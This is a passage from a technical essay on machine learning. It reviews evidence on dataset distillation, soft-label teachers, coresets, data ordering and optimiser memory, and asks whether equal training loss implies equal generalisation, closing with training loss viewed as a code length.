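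The small advantage over full data could come entirely from the regularising effect of soft labels, so a fair test would use soft labels for both the distilled and full sets. It would also include the loss on the full training set, which Guo and colleagues do not report. They also point out that parity holds only for the network used in distillation. On CIFAR-10, training on the distilled fifth of the data instead of a random fifth improved accuracy by 2.6 points for a ResNet-18, compared with 7.1 points for the original network. Other architectures still lost accuracy relative to full data.

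### What the images contain

Distilled images often look like coloured noise with a faint outline of a car or a bird. To find out what a network learns from them, Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *What is Dataset Distillation Learning?*, examined sets of ten images per class distilled from CIFAR-10 by four methods: backpropagation through training, gradient matching, trajectory matching and distribution matching. Distribution matching makes the features of synthetic images resemble those of real ones in randomly initialised networks.

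They considered whether a distilled set works like a small sample of the real data or like the full data with training cut short. They trained 520 networks on random subsets of the real images and one network on all of them, saving copies of that one as it trained. They then compared predictions on test images between networks of about the same accuracy. For all four methods, the network trained on distilled images agreed more often with the early-stopped network than with the subset networks.

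The copies that matched the distilled-data networks in accuracy came from very early in training. The match for the gradient-matching network was from step 35, and the match for backpropagation through training was from step 130. A full pass through the data takes about 200 steps, so even the best of the four sets only brought a network to the accuracy that ordinary training reaches in about two thirds of one pass.

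Two other measurements agree with this. Yang and colleagues trained a network on real images and tested it on distilled ones. Its accuracy on the distilled images stopped improving after about 150 steps, while its accuracy on real test images was still rising. They also measured the curvature of the loss on the distilled images during this training. For trajectory matching and backpropagation through training, the curvature rose and then levelled off within 300 steps, which suggests that further training on those images would have changed the network little. For the other two methods, the curvature fluctuated too much to support a conclusion.

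A network stopped before the end of its first pass has a higher training loss and generalises worse than a fully trained one. If distilled sets of this size mostly reproduce the effect of early training, the usual view of training loss predicts their lower accuracy. The larger sets made by Guo and colleagues deliberately include patterns learned later in training, so they should correspond to a later stopping point.

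The images do contain recognisable information. Yang and colleagues retrained networks with one distilled image left out at a time and checked which test images the networks did worse on. Removing one image mainly affected yellow cars, and removing another mainly affected cars in car parks. But distilled images are a poor substitute for real ones outside the procedure that produced them. Many of their pixel values lie outside the normal range, and for images made by backpropagation through training, clipping the values to that range cut accuracy from 58% to 44%. For some methods, adding between 2 and 50 real images per class to the ten distilled ones made the network less accurate, although extra real data normally helps. The distilled images work as a set tuned to a particular training run, and adding real images disrupts it.

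### Images first, labels afterwards

These methods are difficult to use on the full ImageNet, which has a thousand classes and larger pictures. Memory is one obstacle, and the lack of a useful training signal can be another. Dey and colleagues computed the trajectory-matching distance for a ResNet-18 on Tiny ImageNet and found that it was about 0.999 for every dataset they tried, good or bad. A value of 1 means that the student has got no closer to the expert, so the distance gave the optimiser no useful signal, and ten thousand steps of distillation hardly changed the distance.

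Most ImageNet methods therefore give up the two-level problem and make the images and labels separately. *Rectified Decoupled Dataset Distillation* (Zhong, Sun and colleagues, 2025) describes this approach, which began with SRe²L. The approach first trains a classifier on all of ImageNet. It then starts from noise and adjusts the pixels until the classifier assigns each image to the intended class and the averages and variances inside the classifier match those for real images. Finally, the same classifier acts as a teacher, supplying a new soft label for each randomly cropped or blended version of an image that a student network trains on.

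Later methods changed how the images are made. RDED cuts patches from real photographs, keeps those that are easiest for a classifier to label and joins several into one picture. Minimax and D⁴M use diffusion models, which generate pictures by removing noise step by step. None of these methods uses the original outer objective, which measures how well a student trained on the distilled images does on the full training set.

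The labels, meanwhile, have become very large. SRe²L uses 300 soft labels for each image, one for each altered version, and each label has a thousand probabilities. Each image's labels therefore contain 300,000 numbers, about twice as many as its pixel values. A set of "ten images per class" comes with three million soft labels, whereas the original dataset has 1.2 million hard ones.

### Random images with soft labels

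As a control, Qin, Deng and Alvarez-Melis (2024), in *A Label is Worth a Thousand Images in Dataset Distillation*, replaced the synthetic images with randomly chosen real ones and kept the labelling procedure. On ImageNet with 50 images per class, random images scored 54.3% and SRe²L's images scored 46.8%. Random images still scored 47.9% with a single fixed soft label per image instead of 300, but only 20.4% with hard labels.

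Three later studies repeated the comparison with newer methods. Zhong and colleagues retested eight methods under one training recipe. With ten images per class, the spread in accuracy fell from 27.3 points in the published results (21.3% to 48.6%) to 6.7 points under the common recipe. SRe²L rose from 21.3% to 40.2% with no change in how it makes its images. Much of that gain came from smaller batches, which added nearly ten points for various methods. Dey and colleagues tested five large-scale methods, and Mittal, Mehra and Kimball (2026), in *Rethinking Dataset Distillation for Classification*, tested seven.

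The table shows the results for a ResNet-18 on ImageNet. The soft labels come from one teacher, which labels many altered versions of each image.

| Study | Images per class | Random, hard labels | Random, soft labels | Best distilled set, soft labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qin and colleagues | 10 | 3.9% | 25.8% | 21.3% |
| | 50 | 20.4% | 54.3% | 46.8% |
| Zhong and colleagues | 10 | 6.1% | 45.8% | 46.9% |
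| | 50 | 25.8% | 61.8% | 60.4% |
| Dey and colleagues | 10 | 5.1% | 28.8% | 34.2% |
| | 50 | 28.5% | 58.1% | 58.1% |
| Mittal and colleagues | 10 | 9.3% | 44.6% | 46.0% |
| | 50 | 39.2% | 60.6% | 60.4% |

At 50 images per class, random images with soft labels did at least as well as the best distilled set in every study. At ten per class, the best distilled set was ahead by 1 to 5 points in three of the four studies. Zhong and colleagues write that random images beat every method on ImageNet, but in their own results three methods are slightly ahead at ten per class. Switching from hard to soft labels added 20 to 40 points in almost every row, far more than any choice of images did.

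The pattern doesn't hold for every small dataset. On CIFAR-10 with ten images per class, Qin and colleagues found that the best distillation method scored 69.4%, while random images with soft labels scored 46.3%. The distillation method learns its labels together with its images, so the gap isn't due to the images alone. But the 11-point advantage on Tiny ImageNet with hard labels also shows that optimised images can improve accuracy on small problems.

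### What a teacher passes on

A hard label is like a single draw from the possible answers, while a soft label estimates all their probabilities. Suppose an image of a given kind belongs to class A with probability 0.7. Estimating that probability from hard labels with a typical error of 0.05 takes about 84 examples. A good teacher can provide the estimate in one soft label, but only because the teacher has already trained on many similar images.

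Qin and colleagues show how much information soft labels can carry. On Tiny ImageNet, they removed every image of one class from a small training set but left that class's probabilities in the soft labels of the remaining images. The student's accuracy on the missing class fell only a little. They then kept the images of the class but deleted its probability from the labels of all the other images. With one image per class, accuracy on that class fell to zero. The student was learning what a class looks like largely from the probabilities the teacher gave that class on images of other classes.

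The best teacher for a tiny dataset is one whose training stopped early. With one image per class on Tiny ImageNet, the best labels came from a teacher at epoch 11, which gave a German shepherd its highest class probability, just 2%, for bison. Later teachers were more accurate, but their labels were closer to hard labels and contained less information about the similarities between classes. Artificially softening those labels helped, but the later teachers were still less useful than the early one. Panigrahi and colleagues' parity experiments showed the same pattern.

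Qin and colleagues also kept a set of real images fixed and learned only their labels by backpropagating through training. This procedure uses no teacher, but the learned labels closely resembled those from a teacher stopped early, at about epoch 13 for one image per class and epoch 25 for ten. This fits Yang and colleagues' finding about early training, and it suggests that the original two-level method and the use of a teacher store much the same information.

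*Soft-Label Dataset Distillation and Text Dataset Distillation* (2019) showed that five synthetic images with soft labels were enough for a network with fixed starting weights to reach 90% of its original accuracy on MNIST. Hard labels assign each image to a single class, so five hard-labelled images could represent at most five of the ten digits.

Using a teacher is a sensible way to train a small network when a good large one already exists. The result is misleading only when taken as evidence that 50 images per class can replace the full 1.2 million. The student learns from a network trained on all 1.2 million, and the size of the small dataset doesn't include that network or its labels. The result also can't be evidence against minimising the training loss on the full dataset, because the student depends on a teacher trained that way.

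### Distilled sets with hard labels

When a student is trained on hard labels, the teacher plays no part in its training, so its accuracy depends on the images. Many large-scale methods do badly on this test. Dey and colleagues found that SRe²L's images gave 9.8% accuracy on ImageNet with 50 images per class, compared with 28.5% for random photographs. Of the five large-scale methods they tested, only RDED, which uses patches of real photographs, reliably beat random selection.

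Mittal and colleagues' comparison included ManifoldGD, a 2026 method that was one of the strongest they tested. It steers a pretrained diffusion model to generate varied, representative pictures of each class. Their hard-label protocol trains a new network for 300 epochs in batches of 64, with random cropping and blending of images and no teacher, and repeats each run three times. With a ResNet-18, ManifoldGD scored 15.6% at ten images per class and 39.3% at 50. Random photographs scored 9.3% and 39.2%, so ManifoldGD's advantage fell from 6.3 percentage points to 0.1.

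A coreset did better at both sizes, scoring 18.9% with ten images per class and 43.5% with 50. Mittal and colleagues built it by rating each photograph on how confidently a classifier had preferred the correct label during training, discarding the hardest and sampling evenly from the rest. This took six hours at either size, while ManifoldGD took 12.8 hours for ten images per class and 51.7 for 50, excluding the training of the diffusion model. On ImageNette, an easy subset of ten classes, ManifoldGD scored higher than the best coreset with ten images per class (60.0% to 57.8%) but lower with 50 (77.2% to 81.7%).

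Dey and colleagues also propose CA2D, a method for hard labels. It trains a network on all of ImageNet with the same amount of computation that the student will have, and finds the photographs for which the network's predictions are still changing near the end of training. It then cuts patches classified with high confidence from photographs of suitable difficulty and joins them as RDED does. With 50 images per class, CA2D scored 41.7%, compared with 38.5% for RDED and 40.2% for a coreset chosen with the same difficulty score. With 100 images per class, the coreset did better, scoring 47.4% to CA2D's 46.3%.

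The same paper includes a network trained on the full dataset with the same computation as the small-set runs, a baseline that distillation studies often omit. Training on a small set for many epochs can take as long as training on the full set for a few, so the number of images alone is a poor measure of the computation saved. At the computation used for ten images per class, the full dataset gave 41.9% accuracy, while the best small set of any kind, with as many soft labels as it could use, gave 35.6%. For 50 images per class, the figures were 62.5% and 59.2%, and for 100 they were 65.9% and 63.3%.

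CA2D's scoring run is nearly identical to this baseline. The method must first train a network on the full dataset, and a network trained this way with that much computation reaches about 62.5%. The set of 50 images per class that CA2D then builds trains a student to 41.7%.

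## Whether equal training loss means equal generalisation

Most studies of curricula, pruning and distillation do not report the loss on the full training set, so they give only indirect evidence about whether equal training loss means equal generalisation. A direct test compares models with the same loss on the same data. In the toy example with five points, thresholds of 0.61 and 0.69 both had zero training loss but different risks. That difference shrinks as data accumulate because a threshold has only one parameter, but it can stay large in models with many parameters.

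### Convex problems where the minimiser fails

Shalev-Shwartz, Shamir and colleagues (2010), in *Learnability, Stability and Uniform Convergence*, construct a convex problem with this property. The model is a list of $d$ numbers, $h_1$ to $h_d$, whose squares add up to at most 1. Each example turns every coordinate on or off by a coin toss, and the loss is

$$\sqrt{\sum_{i\ \text{on}} h_i^2}$$

The best model is all zeros, which has no loss on any example.

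With 10 examples and 1,024 coordinates, a given coordinate is off in all ten examples with probability 1/1,024, so there is a 63% chance that at least one coordinate is never on. A model with a 1 in that coordinate and zeros elsewhere has zero training loss, as does the all-zero model. But the coordinate is on in half of new examples, so the first model's population risk is 0.5, compared with zero for the all-zero model.

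A learner could avoid this by preferring small numbers. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues therefore add a small term to the loss,

$$0.01\sum_i 2^{-i}(h_i-1)^2$$

which pulls every coordinate towards 1. When a coordinate is on in some examples, their loss resists the pull, but nothing resists it when the coordinate is never on. With infinitely many coordinates, some are never on however large the sample is. The minimiser is then unique, lies at the edge of the allowed region and has a risk of at least 0.5. The all-zero model has a training loss and a risk of 0.01. Lowering the training loss from 0.01 to its minimum therefore makes the risk at least 50 times higher.

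These examples need more than $2^m$ coordinates for $m$ training examples. Feldman (2016), in *Generalization of ERM in Stochastic Convex Optimization*, gets a similar failure with only $6m$ parameters. He uses a huge set of directions, no two of them close together. Each example is assigned a random half of these directions, and its loss is the furthest distance the model has moved from the origin along any direction in that half, or 0.5 if that is larger. With so few examples, there is a more than even chance that some direction is in none of their halves. A model one unit from the origin along that direction has the lowest possible training loss, 0.5, but a population risk of 0.75, while a model at the origin has 0.5 for both.

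Feldman's problem has good minimisers as well as bad ones, and he left open whether every minimiser could be bad with so few parameters. Burla and Livni (2026) prove in *All ERMs Can Fail in Stochastic Convex Optimization* that every one could be. Their problem also has $6m$ parameters, and there is at least an even chance that every model whose training loss is within a constant multiple of $m^{-3/2}$ of the minimum has an excess risk above a fixed constant. For 10,000 examples, $m^{-3/2}$ is a millionth.

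One pass of SGD succeeds on all these problems. Each example is new when SGD uses it, so its gradient is an unbiased estimate of the gradient of the population risk. With a suitable step size, the excess risk is of order $1/\sqrt m$, whatever the number of parameters. In the coordinate problem, even with ten examples, the first coordinate that is never on is usually hundreds of places down the list. The factor $2^{-i}$ makes the gradient along that coordinate almost zero, so a single pass hardly moves the model in that direction, whereas exact minimisation moves it all the way to the minimum however small the gradient is.

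A penalty on large weights, with a strength proportional to $1/\sqrt m$, gives the same rate as SGD. Gradient descent on the full training loss also works if it stops early, as measured by the step size times the number of steps. Burla and Livni note that a value around $\sqrt m$ is safe with small enough steps, and prove that a value around $m^{3/2}$ can lead to a constant excess risk. For 10,000 examples, these values are 100 and a million. The shorter run has a higher training loss but a lower risk, so its optimisation error is negative.

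These theorems refute the general claim that a lower training loss means a lower risk, but they concern problems built to be difficult. Burla and Livni stress that convex problems need not behave this way. The examples also do not carry over to ordinary classification and regression. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues explain that ERM works in those settings whenever any method can learn with a guarantee that holds for every distribution. They also prove that every learnable problem can be learned by some method whose training loss approaches the minimum as data accumulate. A nearly minimal training loss is therefore compatible with good generalisation even in the difficult cases.

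### Random labels and warm starts

The same worry can arise on real data because neural networks are so flexible. In *Understanding Deep Learning Requires Rethinking Generalization*, Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2017) replaced the labels of the CIFAR-10 training images with random ones. A standard convolutional network still reached 100% training accuracy, but only about 10% accuracy on test images, no better than guessing. When trained on the true labels, the same network also reached 100% training accuracy, but its test accuracy was about 86%.

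The two runs reached the same training accuracy on different labels. The experiment shows that the network can fit almost any labelling, so a perfect fit combined with a bound based only on capacity cannot explain the 86% test accuracy. It does not compare two models of the same data, because no method could have learned anything useful from the random labels. Another comparison in the same paper kept the true labels, and random cropping and weight decay raised test accuracy to 89% with training accuracy still at 100%. The training losses may still have differed, because weight decay tends to keep the loss a little above zero.

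In *On Warm-Starting Neural Network Training*, Ash and Adams (2020) trained one network on half of CIFAR-10 until it converged, then on the full dataset. They trained another on the full dataset from random weights. Both reached similar training performance, but the first was a few percentage points less accurate on test images. Shrinking the first network's weights and adding noise to them before the second stage removed most of the gap.

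This is a better test because the images, labels and architecture are the same. It is also evidence about data order, since a warm start amounts to a random curriculum in which the training set grows in a single step. Many of the random curricula that Wu and colleagues tried did not cause this harm, perhaps because training did not reach convergence on the early subset.

### The same examples in a fixed sequence

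The largest effect of this kind comes from changing only the sequence. LeDoux (2026), in *The Order Is The Message*, trained a two-layer transformer to add two numbers and give the remainder after division by 9,973. The training set had 300,000 of the roughly 99 million possible pairs. Every network went through all 300,000 once per epoch, in one of four orders:

| Order | Test accuracy | Epochs | Seeds that generalised |
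|---|---|---|---|
| Reshuffled every epoch | 0.30% | 5,000 | 0 of 1 |
| One random order, repeated every epoch | 99.5% | 659 | 6 of 6 |
| Sorted so that the first number rises in steps of 99 | 99.5% | 487 | 5 of 6 |
| Sorted by the answer | 0.01% | 5,000 | 0 of 1 |

The reshuffled network memorised its training set completely, so its training accuracy was at least as good as that of the two successful networks. LeDoux compares accuracy, not loss, but the reshuffled network trained seven to ten times as long, so its training loss was probably no higher than theirs. The network trained on pairs sorted by answer, however, got almost none of its training examples right, so its failure would have been visible in its training loss.

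The order clearly affected the weights. Networks that solve this task represent the numbers as waves around a circle. When the first number rose in steps of 99, the strongest wave had 101 cycles, which is about 9,973 divided by 99. This happened in all six seeds, including the one that did not generalise.

It is less clear that the *sequence* of batches caused the difference. Each value of the first number occurs in about 30 pairs, so a batch of 256 from the sorted list covers only eight or nine values, spaced 99 apart. The grouping of examples into batches could therefore provide the same signal as the order of the batches. A repeated random order also keeps the same examples together in every epoch. LeDoux does not separate grouping from sequence, but a run that kept the contents of each batch fixed and shuffled the order of the batches would do so.

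The task is also unusually favourable to fixed orders. LeDoux points out that any fixed order of numbers on a circle contains some wave patterns that help with addition, and that this need not hold for photographs or text. Even on the same task, the advantage of a fixed order mostly disappears with more data. With a modulus of 97 and about a quarter of all pairs in the training set, reshuffled networks also generalised, taking 253 epochs on average over five seeds, compared with 230 for both fixed orders. The gap was wider with weaker weight decay, where reshuffled networks took 1,776 epochs and those trained in the fixed random order took 1,206.

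LeDoux also estimates that order accounts for about 85% of the size of the average gradient over an epoch. But this share was 87% for the reshuffled network and 89% for the one that learned nothing, so a high share does not mean the order is useful.

### How much the shuffle matters in fine-tuning

Order has a much smaller effect in ordinary fine-tuning. Sweeney (2026), in *Optimizer Memory Makes Shuffle Order a First-Order Source of Fine-Tuning Noise*, traces part of this effect to the optimiser. AdamW, the usual choice for language models, updates the weights using a running average of recent gradients, so each batch keeps affecting the weights for some steps after it is processed. With typical settings, by the end of a 16-step window the first batch's gradient has had 81% of its full effect and the last batch's only 10%. Swapping the two batches therefore changes the weights at the end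 of the window.

Halving the learning rate cuts the typical difference between batch orders to a quarter with plain SGD, which keeps no running average of past gradients, but only to about half with AdamW or any other optimiser that does. Sweeney confirmed these rates by replaying the same batches in different orders from one saved state of a 1-billion-parameter model.

Sweeney tested whether this matters in practice by fine-tuning Llama-3.2-1B on two mixtures of mathematics and code, split 50/50 and 70/30, using 25 shuffles of each mixture at each learning rate. The table gives the loss on held-out text. The last column gives the number of shuffles needed, by Sweeney's formula, to detect a gap of the measured size four times out of five.

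| Learning rate | Mean gap between mixtures | Standard deviation from order | Pairs of runs with the wrong sign | Shuffles needed per mixture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.00005 | 0.0016 | 0.0011 | 16.5% | 8 |
| 0.0001 | 0.0008 | 0.0017 | 33.0% | 65 |
| 0.0002 | −0.0013 | 0.0042 | 43.7% | 174 |

At the highest learning rate, comparing one run of each mixture identifies the better mixture little more often than chance. The noise is tiny in absolute terms, since a loss difference of 0.0042 changes perplexity by about 0.4%. Sweeney compares held-out losses, not training losses, so the experiment measures how much order matters but doesn't test whether the better run could have been identified from its training loss. Like Chen and colleagues' repeated runs, it mainly gives a reason to distrust small differences between data recipes.

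Order and optimiser memory are also hard to separate from other traces of a run's history. In *Training Memory in Deep Neural Networks*, Sevetlidis and Pavlidis (2026) review many of these traces, including averaged weights and stored statistics of earlier batches, and find no standard way to measure how much each one matters.

### Equal pretraining loss and other tasks

With language models, people usually want to know whether pretraining loss predicts performance on other tasks. Liu, Xie and colleagues (2022) tested this in *Same Pre-training Loss, Better Downstream*, using artificial text from a random grammar. They could generate unlimited text, so overfitting was not an issue, and they could calculate the lowest possible loss exactly. They trained models to fill in missing words, then used a simple classifier on each model's internal features to identify parts of the grammar.

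They trained one 235-million-parameter transformer normally and another with an additional objective designed to make its features less useful while keeping its loss the same. As a third model, they used a lookup table whose features were the exact probabilities of the missing word.

| Model | Pretraining loss | Task A | Task B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal training | 3.204 | 89.9% | 49.2% |
| Trained to have worse features | 3.206 | 83.1% | 42.3% |
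| Lookup table | 3.196 (the minimum) | 71.2% | 39.7% |

The two transformers have slightly different losses, 0.008 and 0.010 above the minimum. But this cannot explain the difference of about 7 points, because the lookup table has the lowest loss and does worst. The reported spread is 0.3 to 1.5 points, although it seems to come from repeating the classifier, not the pretraining.

Even without sabotage, larger models had better features than smaller ones with almost the same loss, by 2.0 to 6.9 points on three kinds of artificial text. Features also kept improving after the loss had stopped falling. Liu and colleagues link this to flatness, meaning how little the loss rises when the weights change slightly. They prove that, once SGD has reached the minimum, the noise from its batches makes it drift towards flatter solutions. In their experiments, the flatter models also did better.

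The loss here is measured on new text, so the models had equal population risk on the pretraining task. The result shows that two models can predict missing words equally well and still differ in how useful their features are for other tasks. It does not show that equal training loss can hide overfitting.

Recent work on ordinary text finds smaller discrepancies of the same kind. *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity* (2026) compares models pretrained with different amounts of weight decay and then fine-tuned on reasoning tasks. Models with lower validation loss after pretraining usually did better after fine-tuning. But in three of the five groups of models, a model with lower loss did worse than one with higher loss, and the weight decay that minimised the loss did not always give the best results after fine-tuning.

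Other studies find the loss more reliable. *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* (2026) plotted downstream scores against validation loss for models of several sizes, trained with different ways of expanding the data, and all the models fell on a single curve. This held for average accuracy on five benchmarks and for how well the models predicted the correct answers to harder questions. *Scaling Repeated-Data Pretraining* (2026) compared batch sizes for models with 153 million to 1.5 billion parameters. Where the downstream results showed a clear trend, the same batch size was best for both downstream performance and validation loss. Accuracy on individual tasks was much noisier.

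These findings are compatible. When losses vary widely, as they do between small and large models, the overall trend is strong and the scatter around it looks minor. The scatter matters more when losses are nearly equal, as they often are when choosing between two data orders or two filters. Downstream performance is also harder to predict when the task's data differ greatly from the pretraining data. *How Well Do Large-Scale Chemical Language Models Transfer to Downstream Tasks?* (2026) cites earlier evidence that performance may then stop improving predictably as pretraining data grow.

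### The loss on examples the model has not yet used

All of these comparisons use the loss on held-out or freshly generated text. In one-pass training, the ordinary training loss gives almost the same information, provided that it is recorded before the model learns from the example. Let $\theta_t$ be the weights at step $t$ and $z_t$ the next example with its label. The weights depend only on earlier examples, so if $z_t$ is an independent draw from the distribution,

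$$\mathbb{E}\big[\ell(\theta_t; z_t)\,\big|\,\theta_t\big] = R(\theta_t)$$

The loss on the new example is therefore an unbiased estimate of the current model's population risk, but only until the update fits the weights to that example.

In the coordinate problem, this loss would reveal the bad model almost immediately. Each new example has an even chance of turning on the coordinate that was off in the first ten, in which case the loss is 1. The guarantee for one-pass SGD relies on the same property. The average of these losses over a run estimates the average risk of the models it produces. When the loss is convex, averaging those models' weights gives a model whose risk is no higher than their average risk.

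If two one-pass runs on shuffled data from the same distribution have the same recent training loss, averaged over enough batches, they generalise about equally well to that distribution. Recent loss is unreliable as an estimate of generalisation when the next example isn't drawn at random from that distribution, as with the sorted text in many language-model curricula. Picking the examples with the highest loss makes the estimate too high. Duplicates in the text make it too low, because the model has already trained on some of the examples counted as new.

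### Training loss as a code length

The sum of these losses over a whole run, measured in bits, is about the number of bits needed to send the tokens to someone else. Jiang and Zhou (2025), in *A compression perspective on curriculum learning*, explain this with a sender and a receiver. A good predictor is also a good compressor, because a token to which it gives probability $p$ takes about $-\log_2 p$ bits to send. For example, a token with probability 1/8 takes three bits.

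Sending the weights of a large trained model would use up everything saved by compression. The sender and receiver can instead run the same training program from the same random seed. The sender encodes the first document with the untrained model, the receiver decodes it, and both take the same training step on it. They then do the same with the second document, and so on. The total message is the short program plus

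$$-\sum_{t}\log_2 p_{\theta_t}(z_t)$$

which is the sum of the one-pass losses, or the area under the training-loss curve. A model that learns faster gives a shorter code.

The sender can choose the order of the documents, and their order changes the code length. In the two-example model from the discussion of early stopping, the losses were $\tfrac12(\theta-1)^2$ and $2\theta^2$, with a start at $\theta=0$ and a step size of 0.2. If the first example comes first, the losses before each update are 0.50 and 0.08, for a total of 0.58. In the reverse order they are 0 and 0.50, for a total of 0.50. The second order gives a shorter code and also ends with a lower average training loss. The effect comes from gradient descent, not from the data. An ideal Bayesian learner that treats the documents as interchangeable gives the collection the same probability, and therefore the same code length, in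 any order.

Jiang and Zhou propose choosing the data order that makes the code shortest. The same idea applies to filtering. The program can skip training on some documents, but the sender still has to transmit them at the end, using the finished model. Leaving documents out of training is therefore worthwhile only if it shortens the code for the whole collection, so the choice of what to leave out depends on a training loss on *all* the data.

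Finding the best order is impractical, since even ten documents have 3.6 million orders. For small networks, Jiang and Zhou report that a learned search found orders that clearly beat shuffling. Their much simpler method for language models, Adaptive Data Optimization, groups documents by source, forecasts how the loss on each source will fall, and adjusts the mixture during training. They report better downstream results than competing methods, but say that the method does not minimise the area under the loss curve, which is the code length. Its success is therefore not evidence that a shorter code produces a better model. The area also counts early losses as heavily as late ones, so a model that learns quickly and then stalls can have a shorter code than one that ends up better.
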